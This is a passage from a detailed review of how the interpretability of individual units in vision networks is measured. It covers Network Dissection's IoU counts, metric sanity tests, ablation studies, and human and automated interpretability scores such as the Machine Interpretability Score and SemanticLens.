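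The reply is fair about the score, but it doesn't justify calling these units "detectors". If the mask and the buses cover equal areas, an IoU of 0.15 implies that only about a quarter of the mask lies on buses. The same IoU also seems to mean different things in different networks, which is a more serious problem for comparisons. In VGG-16, the bus units with higher IoUs also had higher precision. In the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the bus unit with the highest IoU had no buses among its top 100 images, while a unit with an IoU of 0.08 had 58. About a third of that network's published bus detectors had a precision of zero.

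Bau and colleagues got a much better result when they tested VGG-16's airplane unit, which has an IoU of 0.09, on whole images. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* reports that a single threshold on this unit separates ImageNet's two airplane classes from the rest with 85.6% balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of airplane images above the threshold and the share of other images below it, so guessing gives 50%.

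Much of the apparent conflict with Gale and colleagues comes from using different measures. If the airplane unit responds to 85.6% of airplane images and ignores 85.6% of other images, its balanced accuracy is 85.6%. But if two classes in a thousand are airplanes, only about 1.2% of the images it responds to show airplanes, which is its precision. Balanced accuracy is more relevant for judging whether the unit carries information about airplanes, while precision is more relevant for inferring what is in a picture from the unit's response.

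Hit rates can also be misleading without false alarm rates. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) labelled the 64 units of a fully connected layer and counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of new images of the concept activated the unit. Half of the units passed. One of them, labelled "snowy mountain", responded to 95% of snowy mountain images but also to 53% of other images.

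### Which scores can recognize a good label

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, systematically compares such measures and shows that those used in 19 earlier studies, including Network Dissection, can be written in the same form. One list of numbers records how strongly a unit responds to each input, a second records whether the concept is present, and the score is a function of the two lists. The studies differ in the function, the source of the concept labels, the choice of inputs, and whether each input is an image, a pixel or a word.

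Their example is a unit that responds only to pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The table uses the terms as defined above. (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng swap "precision" and "recall", because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity.)

| Proposed label | Precision | Hit rate | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
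| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a unit that detects pets, precision is as high for the label "animal" as for "pet", because every picture that activates the unit shows an animal. The hit rate is as high for "dog" or "cat" as for "pet", because every dog and every cat activates the unit. Only IoU singles out the right label. This is a serious problem for the common practice of showing people the images that activate a unit most strongly and asking whether a label fits, since that measures only precision and will accept labels that are far too general.

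Oikarinen, Yan and Weng turned the example into two tests. The missing-labels test deletes a random half of the concept's labels to imitate a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds the label to random inputs until it is twice as common, to imitate one that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests, as IoU does, dropping from 1 to 0.5 for a unit that matches its concept perfectly. They ran the tests on simulated units and on real units from vision and language models. A score passed only if it fell for more than 90% of units every time.

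| Score | Real units whose score fell with missing labels | Real units whose score fell with extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0.0% | fails |
| Hit rate | 45.7% | 99.8% | fails |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | fails |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |

Only five of 18 scores clearly passed: IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score and the area under the precision-recall curve. Most failures came from rare concepts. If a concept appears in one image in a thousand, doubling the number of images labelled with it alters so few labels that ordinary accuracy hardly changes.

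IoU did less well in a second comparison, which used units whose meaning is known, such as output units. The researchers measured how consistently each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Correlation averaged 0.88, IoU 0.81 and precision 0.67. The researchers suggested that IoU loses information by reducing each activation to "on" or "off", and that no single threshold suits every unit.

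These results support Network Dissection's use of IoU to pick a label from a list, but they provide little evidence about the count, which also depends on an absolute cut-off and on which labels are available.

Network Dissection chooses and scores a label on the same images, so the winning score out of 1,197 is likely to be somewhat too high. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a limit on the error. With probability 1 − δ, the IoU measured on the probe images differs from the true value, for every one of C concepts at once, by at most

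√(ln(2C/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of images in which the unit is active, the concept is present, or both. For 1,197 concepts and 95% confidence, n = 500 gives a possible error of 0.10, more than twice the cut-off of 0.04. Reducing it to 0.02 would take about 13,500 images. The limit is a worst case, and it treats each image as a single yes or no where Network Dissection counts pixels, so typical errors are probably smaller. Still, it gives a reason to distrust matches to rare concepts that only just pass.

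Scores that fail the tests are still in use. *LINE* (2026), which labels units in vision models, relies on a benchmark that generates pictures of the proposed concept and compares the unit's response to them with its response to ordinary photographs. Both of the benchmark's scores, one of which is the difference in mean activation, fail the missing-labels test. Generated pictures of dogs don't show how a unit responds to cats, so such benchmarks tend to accept labels that are too narrow. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) points out that a unit with a high mean activation may respond just as strongly to many other prompts, and adds a correlation measured on real images.

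### A score without fixed cut-offs

In *Semantic Bottlenecks*, Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2021) proposed a replacement for the count that needs neither of Network Dissection's two thresholds. They objected that a network could get a perfect result if all its units had an IoU just above 0.04, which would give "a false sense of security".

Their score, the area under the inspectability curve (AUiC), replaces the activation threshold with a search. For each unit and concept, it finds the threshold that gives the best match. It measures the match by averaging two IoUs, one for the region inside the mask and the label, and one for the region outside both. Each unit then keeps its best concept. Instead of choosing a cut-off ξ for this averaged IoU, the method calculates the share of units that pass at every value from 0.5 to 1 and takes the area under the resulting curve:

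AUiC = 2 ∫ (share of units with averaged IoU ≥ ξ) dξ, from ξ = 0.5 to 1

This amounts to giving each unit partial credit of 2 × (averaged IoU) − 1, or zero if that is negative, and averaging the credit over the layer. A unit whose mask and concept each cover 0.5% of the pixels, and whose ordinary IoU is exactly 0.04, has an averaged IoU of 0.515. It gets a credit of 0.03, while a perfect detector gets 1. Network Dissection would count a unit whose ordinary IoU is just above 0.04 the same as a perfect detector.

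Losch and colleagues could check the labels because they had trained each unit in a layer to represent a given concept. For a unit trained on lampshades, ordinary IoU gave the label "painted" and the averaged version gave "shade". For one trained on hair, ordinary IoU gave "torso", while the averaged version ranked "person" slightly above "hair".

Searching for a threshold matters most for units with unusual activations. If a unit outputs only 0 or 1, and outputs 1 at more than 0.5% of positions, Network Dissection sets its threshold at 1. No activation exceeds 1, so the mask is empty. In a layer with 25 units of this kind, Network Dissection labelled 4 and the new method labelled 20. Ordinary rectified units don't have this problem, so the example is weak evidence about AlexNet or VGG-16.

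The AUiC is an average, so it doesn't automatically grow with the width of a layer. It measures how well a typical unit matches some concept but ignores variety, so a layer of a hundred excellent sky detectors would score very highly. A researcher would need another measure to count how many concepts the layer covers. Losch and colleagues applied the AUiC to networks that segment street scenes, so their results don't settle how the five image classifiers rank.

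### Switching units off

Even a perfect detector could be useless to the network if later layers didn't use its output. Researchers usually test whether a unit matters by ablation, which means setting its output to zero and measuring the change in the network's performance. Ablation studies of selective units have reached seemingly contradictory conclusions, largely because they changed and measured different things.

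| Study | What it changed | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Morcos and colleagues (2018) | set one unit to zero at a time | error over all classes |
| Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) | set one unit to zero at a time | accuracy overall and in each class |
| *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) | set the units most or least important to a class to zero | accuracy in telling that class from all others |
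| Leavitt and Morcos (2020) | removed nothing, but rewarded or penalized class selectivity during training | accuracy over all classes |

Morcos and colleagues found that class-selective units, which respond mainly to one class, were no more important to the network than other units. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In their CIFAR-10 network it was −0.43, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm, though the negative correlation came mostly from the early layers. They warned that studying highly selective units may be misleading.

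Zhou, Sun and colleagues reproduced the small effect on overall accuracy but found large losses in individual classes. When they removed a unit for beds from conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places, overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, while accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With 365 classes, a 23-point loss in one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points. For more than half of the conv5 units, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

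The worst of 365 results will look bad partly by chance. As a control, Zhou, Sun and colleagues rotated the layer at random and removed one of the new directions at a time. The largest losses were smaller than for the original units, so the effect of removing an arbitrary direction doesn't fully explain the damage to particular classes.

In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues removed groups of units from the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on Places365. For each scene class, they ranked the layer's 512 units by how much removing each one hurt performance on that class in the training images. They then tested the effect of removing groups of units on separate images. The four most important units for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

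| Units removed | Ski resorts against all other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important to ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern held across all classes. Removing a class's 20 most important units lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. Each scene depends on a small part of the layer, and for ski resorts, the units in that part have labels that make sense for the scene.

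However, the researchers chose these units for their importance and looked at their labels afterwards. The experiment therefore shows that important units can be detectors, but not that detectors are generally important. Evidence on whether removing units with higher IoUs does more damage is mixed. In VGG-16, units that ranked among the four most important for many classes had higher IoUs than units that were important to one class or none. In AlexNet, Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that removing units with higher IoUs did more damage to the worst-hit class but less damage to overall accuracy. IoU was also more weakly related to damage to the worst-hit class than class selectivity was. The size of a unit's weights, which has nothing to do with its meaning, predicted both kinds of damage.

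The labels do contain information about what a unit is for. Zhou, Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier on units from three AlexNets to predict which scene class removing a unit would hurt most, using only the unit's IoU with every concept. It picked the correct class out of 365 for 38.7% of units from two other AlexNets.

The most direct test used an image generator, because there the researchers did select units by IoU. They removed the 20 units that best matched trees from a generator of church scenes, and the area covered by trees fell by 53.3% over 10,000 images. Buildings stayed intact, and walls appeared where trees had hidden them. The matched units therefore help to produce trees, but nearly half of the tree area remained without them. A classifier uses its units for a different purpose, so the result may not apply to AlexNet or ResNet-152.

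### Training without selective units

Leavitt and Morcos argued that ablation can't settle whether a network needs to learn selective units. A trained network depends on the units it has learned, so removing one may do harm even if the network could have learned to work without it. Ablation can also miss an essential feature, because removing one of several copies of it may do no harm.

Penalizing class selectivity during training avoids both problems. Besides the gain in accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, Leavitt and Morcos found that reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 in a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by only about 2%. The most selective combinations of units they could find had also become less selective, so the networks had not simply moved their selectivity from single units into combinations.

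This is good evidence that a network can classify images without class-selective units. It doesn't contradict the ablations, which concern how a finished network works, because a network can depend on units that it could have been trained to do without. It also doesn't show that networks can do without units for snow or beds, since those units may have low class selectivity. The corresponding test for Network Dissection would be to penalize matches to concepts during training, which nobody did in these studies.

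### Matches and working parts

Some matched units clearly matter to the network, but the number of matched units can overstate or understate how many units matter. ResNet-152 has about ten units for each object that it matches, and removing one of them might change very little. An essential unit may match no concept, because Broden lacks a label for what it does or because it contributes to several concepts at once.

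In the rotation experiment, an AlexNet layer lost 80% of its unique detectors, although the network could still give the same outputs. The rotation affects whether someone can remove beds, and little else, by switching off one unit. A higher count of detectors may indicate that more of a network's work can be selectively changed through single units, but the ablation studies covered too few architectures to show whether that holds across networks.

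Researchers could test whether the counted units matter to a network by removing all the detectors for one concept and measuring how much accuracy drops on the classes that depend on that concept. They could then remove the same number of unlabelled units with similar activations and compare the two drops. Counting only the concepts whose detectors caused a clearly larger drop would give a number for each network based on units it uses. This number would probably be smaller than the number of unique detectors, and it might rank the networks differently.

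## Asking people, and scores calibrated to people

Network Dissection replaced human raters with labelled images, so an obvious check is whether people agree with its results. They might reject the labels it gives to units, or find the units of a high-scoring network no easier to understand than those of a low-scoring one. The original validation tested only the labels.

### The original validation

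Zhou and colleagues started with the phrases that three workers per unit had written for an AlexNet in the 2014 study. They used the most common phrase as the unit's description, or the one given with the most confidence if the workers disagreed. Other raters then judged whether each description was valid, and the comparison included only units whose descriptions passed.

In the comparison, raters saw fifteen images with the strongly activating patches highlighted. Either the human phrase or Network Dissection's label appeared below the images, with no indication of its source, and raters voted on whether it described most of the patches.

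| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units with a valid human description | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Yes votes for human phrases | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Yes votes for Network Dissection's labels | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

The method's labels did best in conv5, the layer that most comparisons of AlexNets use, and worst in conv1. Within conv5, acceptance varied a lot by type of concept. For the 21 scene units, raters accepted the method's labels slightly more often than the human phrases (86% against 81%). For the 23 texture units, they accepted only 39% of the method's labels, against 96% of the human phrases. Nearly a third of the concepts in MIT CSAIL's list for AlexNet (20 of 64) are textures, the category whose labels raters accepted least often.

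The comparison left out every unit without a valid human description, which was 24% of conv5 and 41% of conv1. So it doesn't show how often the method gives a confident label to a unit that means nothing to people. The human phrases also had an advantage because they had already passed one vote. On the other hand, MIT CSAIL's list has only 102 detectors in conv5, so many of the 194 labels probably had an IoU below 0.04. Raters might have accepted more than 71% of the labels that enter the count.

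All of this concerns labels within a single AlexNet. Researchers have to ask people about units from several networks to find out whether they agree with a ranking of those networks.

### Nine networks in one human study

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) measured interpretability with the same kind of task as Colin and colleagues' 2024 study. Participants see some images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then pick which of two new images activates it more. They don't name anything, so the result doesn't depend on a list of labelled concepts, although the method still relies on the assumption that single units are the right things to examine.

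More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks, and about 76,000 of those passed every quality check. People's accuracy was around 80% for all nine networks, and most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. No network did better than GoogLeNet, the oldest. The vision transformer ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network, did worse. The networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85% and had no clear relation to how well people understood their units.

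The ranking of networks depends somewhat on the kind of images used to show participants what a unit responds to. Zimmermann and colleagues also ran the task with computer-generated images, made to activate the unit as strongly as possible, instead of photographs. People did worse with the generated images on every network. With these images, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored significantly higher than every other network except GoogLeNet, but it did not have this lead with photographs.

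People also understood the units much less well than you would conclude from the 80% accuracy. The two images to choose between were normally those with the unit's most extreme activations in ImageNet. When Zimmermann and colleagues drew them from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead, accuracy dropped sharply for both networks they tested, an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained with CLIP's method. Network Dissection has a similar limitation, because it uses only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations.

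### Why the human ranking differs from the count

ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 lead the concept count, and GoogLeNet is fourth of five. In the human study, models related to ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 did not beat GoogLeNet. But the two comparisons differ in almost every other respect.

| | Concept count | Human study |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-152, DenseNet-161 | GoogLeNet, three versions of ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201, ConvNeXt-B, two versions of ViT-B |
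| Layers | last convolutional layer | layers throughout the network |
| Units | all units in the layer | about 85 per network, drawn at random |
| Test for each unit | overlap with a concept in Broden | whether people can tell which image activates it more |
| Score for the network | number of different concepts | average accuracy per unit |

GoogLeNet is the only architecture in both the human study and the count's ranking. It is in the lower half of that ranking, but the human study shows this doesn't mean people find its units obscure. The study doesn't otherwise test the lower half, because it didn't include AlexNet or VGG-16. The 2024 study includes VGG-16, and people understood its units about as well as ResNet-50's.

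The last row of the table may matter most. A wide layer can match many concepts simply because it has many units, but extra units don't raise an average. ResNet-152 could cover far more concepts than GoogLeNet even if its typical unit were no clearer, and then both rankings would be right. The share of units that are detectors would be a closer counterpart to the human score than the number of unique detectors. Researchers could calculate this share for GoogLeNet from the unit labels that Bau and colleagues released.

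The choice of layers could also have helped GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues followed earlier studies in taking its units only from the ends of its modules, but in the other convolutional networks they also took units from normalization layers. In most of the networks, a layer's position had little effect on human accuracy, whereas the concept count rises steeply towards the last layer. One likely reason is that people can easily recognize an early unit for blue or for diagonal lines, but Broden has only eleven colours and no diagonal lines.

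### An automated version of the task

Human tests are too expensive to run on whole networks. Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) therefore replaced human participants with DreamSim, a model trained to judge the similarity of two images as people do.

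Let E⁺ be the images that strongly activate a unit, E⁻ the images that activate it least, and q⁺ and q⁻ the two images to choose between, of which q⁺ is the right answer. If s(q, E) is the average similarity of an image q to the images in E, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

p = σ(α · [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻) − s(q⁻, E⁺) + s(q⁻, E⁻)])

where σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The constant α is the only part fitted to human data, using 5% of the units from the 2023 study. Suppose that q⁺ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strongly activating images and 0.4 to the others, while q⁻ has similarities of 0.3 and 0.5. The sum in brackets is then 0.4, and the method favours the right answer. If the sum were 0, p would be 0.5, the same as guessing. The Machine Interpretability Score of a unit is the average of p over 20 such pairs.

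The score correlates strongly with human accuracy. For individual units the correlation was 0.80, and random variation in the human data would limit even a perfect score to about 0.82. For whole networks it was 0.98, but this was computed over 14 experimental conditions rather than the nine networks, because two of the networks appear in several settings. If the conditions include the harder versions of the task, as seems likely, the large drop in accuracy from easy to hard accounts for part of the correlation.

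Zimmermann and colleagues got better evidence from a new experiment. They used the score to pick the 42 units predicted to be easiest and the 42 predicted to be hardest in both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, leaving out units that people had already judged, and gave the task to 236 new participants. As predicted, people did best on the easiest units and worst on the hardest, with randomly chosen units in between.

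Without needing people to judge the units, the researchers could score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. GoogLeNet again scored highest, this time with nearly all its layers included, so its lead in the human study probably wasn't just due to which layers the researchers sampled. Network averages ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91. Most of the differences came from the worst units, since the best units scored about 0.95 in nearly every network. More accurate networks tended to have lower scores, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6.

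Three of the results bear directly on the concept count:

- Wider layers had higher average scores, at least among convolutional and linear layers. This supports the idea that wide layers need less superposition, but the evidence is fairly weak, because it compares layers by relative width within each network, and wide layers also tend to be deep.
- Convolutional layers scored slightly higher than batch-normalization layers. This compares layers inside finished networks, so it doesn't show what adding batch normalization does to a network.
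- In a ResNet-50, the average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass through the training data and then declined for the rest of training. In AlexNet, the number of unique detectors kept growing long after the first pass.

The contrast during training suggests that the two measures capture different things. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that a network first learns simple features, such as colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognize. Many units for simple colours would give a high average score but few different concepts. More specialized units could raise the number of concepts while making the typical unit harder to understand. But the architectures and layers also differ, so running both measures on the same network during training would be a better test.

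Like Losch and colleagues' AUiC, the average can hide a lack of variety. *AutoPsych* (Issa, Liu and Klindt, 2026) proposed two automated scores that would together reveal this. The first uses an odd-one-out task to test whether the images that activate a unit belong together. The second extends the task to a set of units to estimate how many distinct concepts they cover. This second score would be close to a count of unique detectors without a fixed list of labels, but the conference abstract doesn't yet give results for any network.

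Zimmermann and colleagues warned that developers could train networks to do well on an automated score without making them easier for people to understand. The same applies to the concept count, which developers could raise by training units on Broden's labels.

### SemanticLens: clarity, redundancy and mixed meanings

A single number per network hides the difference between a layer full of unclear units and a layer full of clear but repetitive ones. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, measured these separately. Their method collects the images that activate a unit most strongly, crops them to the relevant region and passes them to a model such as CLIP, which turns each crop into a vector. It then calculates three scores:

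- Clarity is the average cosine similarity between the vectors of a unit's own images.
- Polysemanticity is high when the images fall into two groups with different meanings. The method splits them into two clusters, adds up the vectors in each, and subtracts the similarity of the two sums from 1.
- Redundancy describes a whole layer. It is the average, over all units, of each unit's similarity to the most similar other unit.

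Suppose ten of a unit's images show dogs and ten show cars, with a similarity of 1 between images of the same kind and 0.2 between a dog and a car. Of the 190 pairs, 90 are of the same kind and 100 are mixed. Clarity is (90 + 100 × 0.2)/190 = 0.58, and polysemanticity is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Network Dissection would give the unit at most one label, either "dog" or "car".

In user studies with at least 218 participants, the computed scores correlated with people's judgments at above 0.74. The scores often did better than the participants in an odd-one-out task. Dreyer and colleagues noted that crowd workers have a reason to hurry, so the scores may not do better than a careful person.

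They compared networks trained on ImageNet at the penultimate layer, just before the class scores. ResNets had clearer units than vision transformers. Among the ResNets, the wide ResNet-101 had more redundancy, which fits the many duplicate detectors in ResNet-152. The narrow ResNet-18 had more polysemantic units, which fits the idea that narrow layers need more superposition.

Dreyer and colleagues found that smaller, less accurate convolutional networks tended to be less interpretable, and that a more extensively trained ResNet-50 had clearer units than the standard one. Results from the Machine Interpretability Score show the opposite relationship with accuracy. The choice of layer is a plausible reason for the difference. Units in the penultimate layer feed directly into the class scores, so better training may tie them more closely to particular classes, while the Machine Interpretability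 Score averages over almost the whole network. If so, more accurate networks may be less interpretable overall but not in their last layers, which are the layers the concept count has mostly measured.

Dreyer and colleagues also trained networks with different settings. In eight training runs per setting, dropout made the units of a VGG-13 clearer but more redundant. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 changed little. Greater clarity should produce more detectors, but redundant detectors don't add to the number of unique ones, so that headline count could rise or fall.

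An L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the absolute values of the activations, improved all three scores. There is a mathematical reason to expect this, because the L1 penalty favours putting a feature in one unit over spreading it across several. If one unit has an activation of 1 and another has 0, the penalty is 1. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives activations of about 0.71 each and a penalty of about 1.41. The L1 penalty depends on the axes in this way, whereas the length of the activation vector does not.

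### How much of the score comes from elimination

In the image-picking task, a participant can sometimes choose the right image without understanding what the unit responds to. For example, if the images that barely activate the unit all show corn, and one of the two candidates also shows corn, the other must be the right answer.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in two networks from the 2023 study. They replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the ranking, at place 25,000 of 50,000, which carry almost no information about the unit. If people had not been answering by elimination, accuracy should have dropped to 50%.

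| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the 2023 study | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23 points | about 26 points |
| Difference as a share of the possible improvement | 57.5% | 56.9% |

ResNet-50 had the higher accuracy originally, but ViT-B/32 has the larger gain over its own baseline. Colin and colleagues concluded that the order of the two networks reverses. That seems too strong, because ResNet-50 could improve by at most 40 points over its baseline and ViT-B/32 by 46.4. As shares of these limits, the two gains are practically equal, as the last row, calculated from their numbers, shows. The control gives a good reason to distrust small differences in the 2023 ranking, but it doesn't show that the vision transformer is easier to understand.

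The Machine Interpretability Score has the same loophole, because its formula includes the similarity to the weakly activating images. Suppose the strongly activating images in the earlier example were uninformative, with a similarity of 0.4 to both candidates. The sum in brackets would be 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1, which still favours the right answer. The score may therefore agree closely with human accuracy partly because both reflect how easy it is to eliminate the wrong image. SemanticLens uses only strongly activating images, so this loophole doesn't affect its finding that ResNets have clearer units than vision transformers.

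### Six vision transformers

Colin and colleagues then designed two tasks that participants could not solve by ruling out a wrong image. Participants saw the photographs that most strongly activated a feature, heatmaps marking where it responded, and a computer-generated image. They either clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph, or described the feature in their own words.

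The features came from sparse autoencoders and were not individual units. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a larger set of directions, with few active at once. For each network, the researchers selected the three features that contributed most to its decision on each of 559 ImageNet photographs. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per network, far more than the 85 or so units in the 2023 study.

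They compared two transformers trained with ImageNet labels, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, with four foundation models of ViT-B's size. Foundation models are networks that developers train on very large datasets and adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learn from images and text. The table gives median scores from 377 participants, except for confidence, where it gives the average.

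| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks (0–100) | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Fit of descriptions to the images | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement between people's descriptions | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Participants' confidence (1–5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

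ViT-B did better than every foundation model on clicks and on both measures of the descriptions. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, but they did worst on its features in two of the three measures. People's confidence that they understand a feature is evidently a poor guide to whether they do, so studies that only ask whether a label looks right also call for caution.

The click score is meant to put every feature on the same scale. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked one, and m the share with a lower value than the heatmap's average. The score is

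s = 0.5 · p/m if p < m, and 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise

If the average is higher than 70% of the pixels and the click lands on a pixel higher than 85% of them, the score is 0.75. Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as chance level, but a click at a random position has an expected score of 0.75 − 0.5m, where m is the fraction of pixels below the average. In this example, that is 0.40. The true chance level therefore differs between features and is lower for those with a small, intense response. These features were more common in the networks that did well, so the error probably works against ViT-B and doesn't explain its lead.

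The size of that lead depends on the heatmap method. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with a second method, ViT-B still ranked first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell from second place to fourth.

The sparse autoencoders are another possible source of bias. They reproduced about 72% of the variation in the activations of the two supervised networks, but 80% to 90% in DINOv2, DINOv3 and SigLIP. Across the six networks, those reproduced more completely tended to have lower click scores (a rank correlation of −0.77, calculated from the published values). Colin and colleagues argued that reproduction quality can't explain their results, since ViT-S and ViT-B have nearly the same quality but different scores. It could still explain part of the gap between the supervised networks and the foundation models if the 28% of variation missing from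 the supervised networks is what people would find hardest to understand.

None of the human scores correlated significantly with accuracy on ImageNet. The correlations were moderately negative (−0.48 to −0.60), and with only six networks, the lack of significance is weak evidence that the scores are unrelated to accuracy. The scores correlated much more strongly (0.82 to 0.99) with how concentrated a feature's response was within the image. For the clicks, this is partly a result of the method, because both measures came from the same heatmaps, but it also held for the written descriptions.

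### Does matching a concept make a unit interpretable?

Colin and colleagues criticized Network Dissection for conflating interpretability with alignment to concepts, and wrote that their results show the two "do not necessarily coincide". But they measured a different kind of alignment, namely whether a network's similarity ratings for images match people's, for example whether it rates a buffalo as closer to a spider than to grass. They did not calculate the IoU of any feature with a labelled concept.

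Their data are not clear evidence against alignment. Agreement with people on broad categories was significantly related to the human scores, with correlations of about 0.85 on one of the two datasets. Agreement on fine distinctions, such as between two species of butterfly, had no significant relation to the scores. If anything, this suggests that networks organized around familiar categories are easier to understand, which is roughly what Network Dissection assumes.

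The original validation gives the criticism better support. People could describe 194 of the 256 units in AlexNet's conv5, while MIT CSAIL's list has only 102 detectors for that layer. Even if all 102 were among the 194, about 90 units made sense to people without matching a concept in Broden closely enough to count. A unit can therefore be interpretable without matching a concept. It is less clear whether every unit that matches one is interpretable. Raters rejected many of the method's labels, but a unit with a bad label may still have a clear meaning.

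A direct test would be to calculate the IoU of each feature in the click experiment and check whether people do better on features with higher IoU. Researchers could also test the ranking of networks by drawing equal numbers of units from the last convolutional layers of AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161, and having people do the same two tasks. The clicks would show how well people understand a typical unit in each network, and the descriptions would show how many different things the units respond to.
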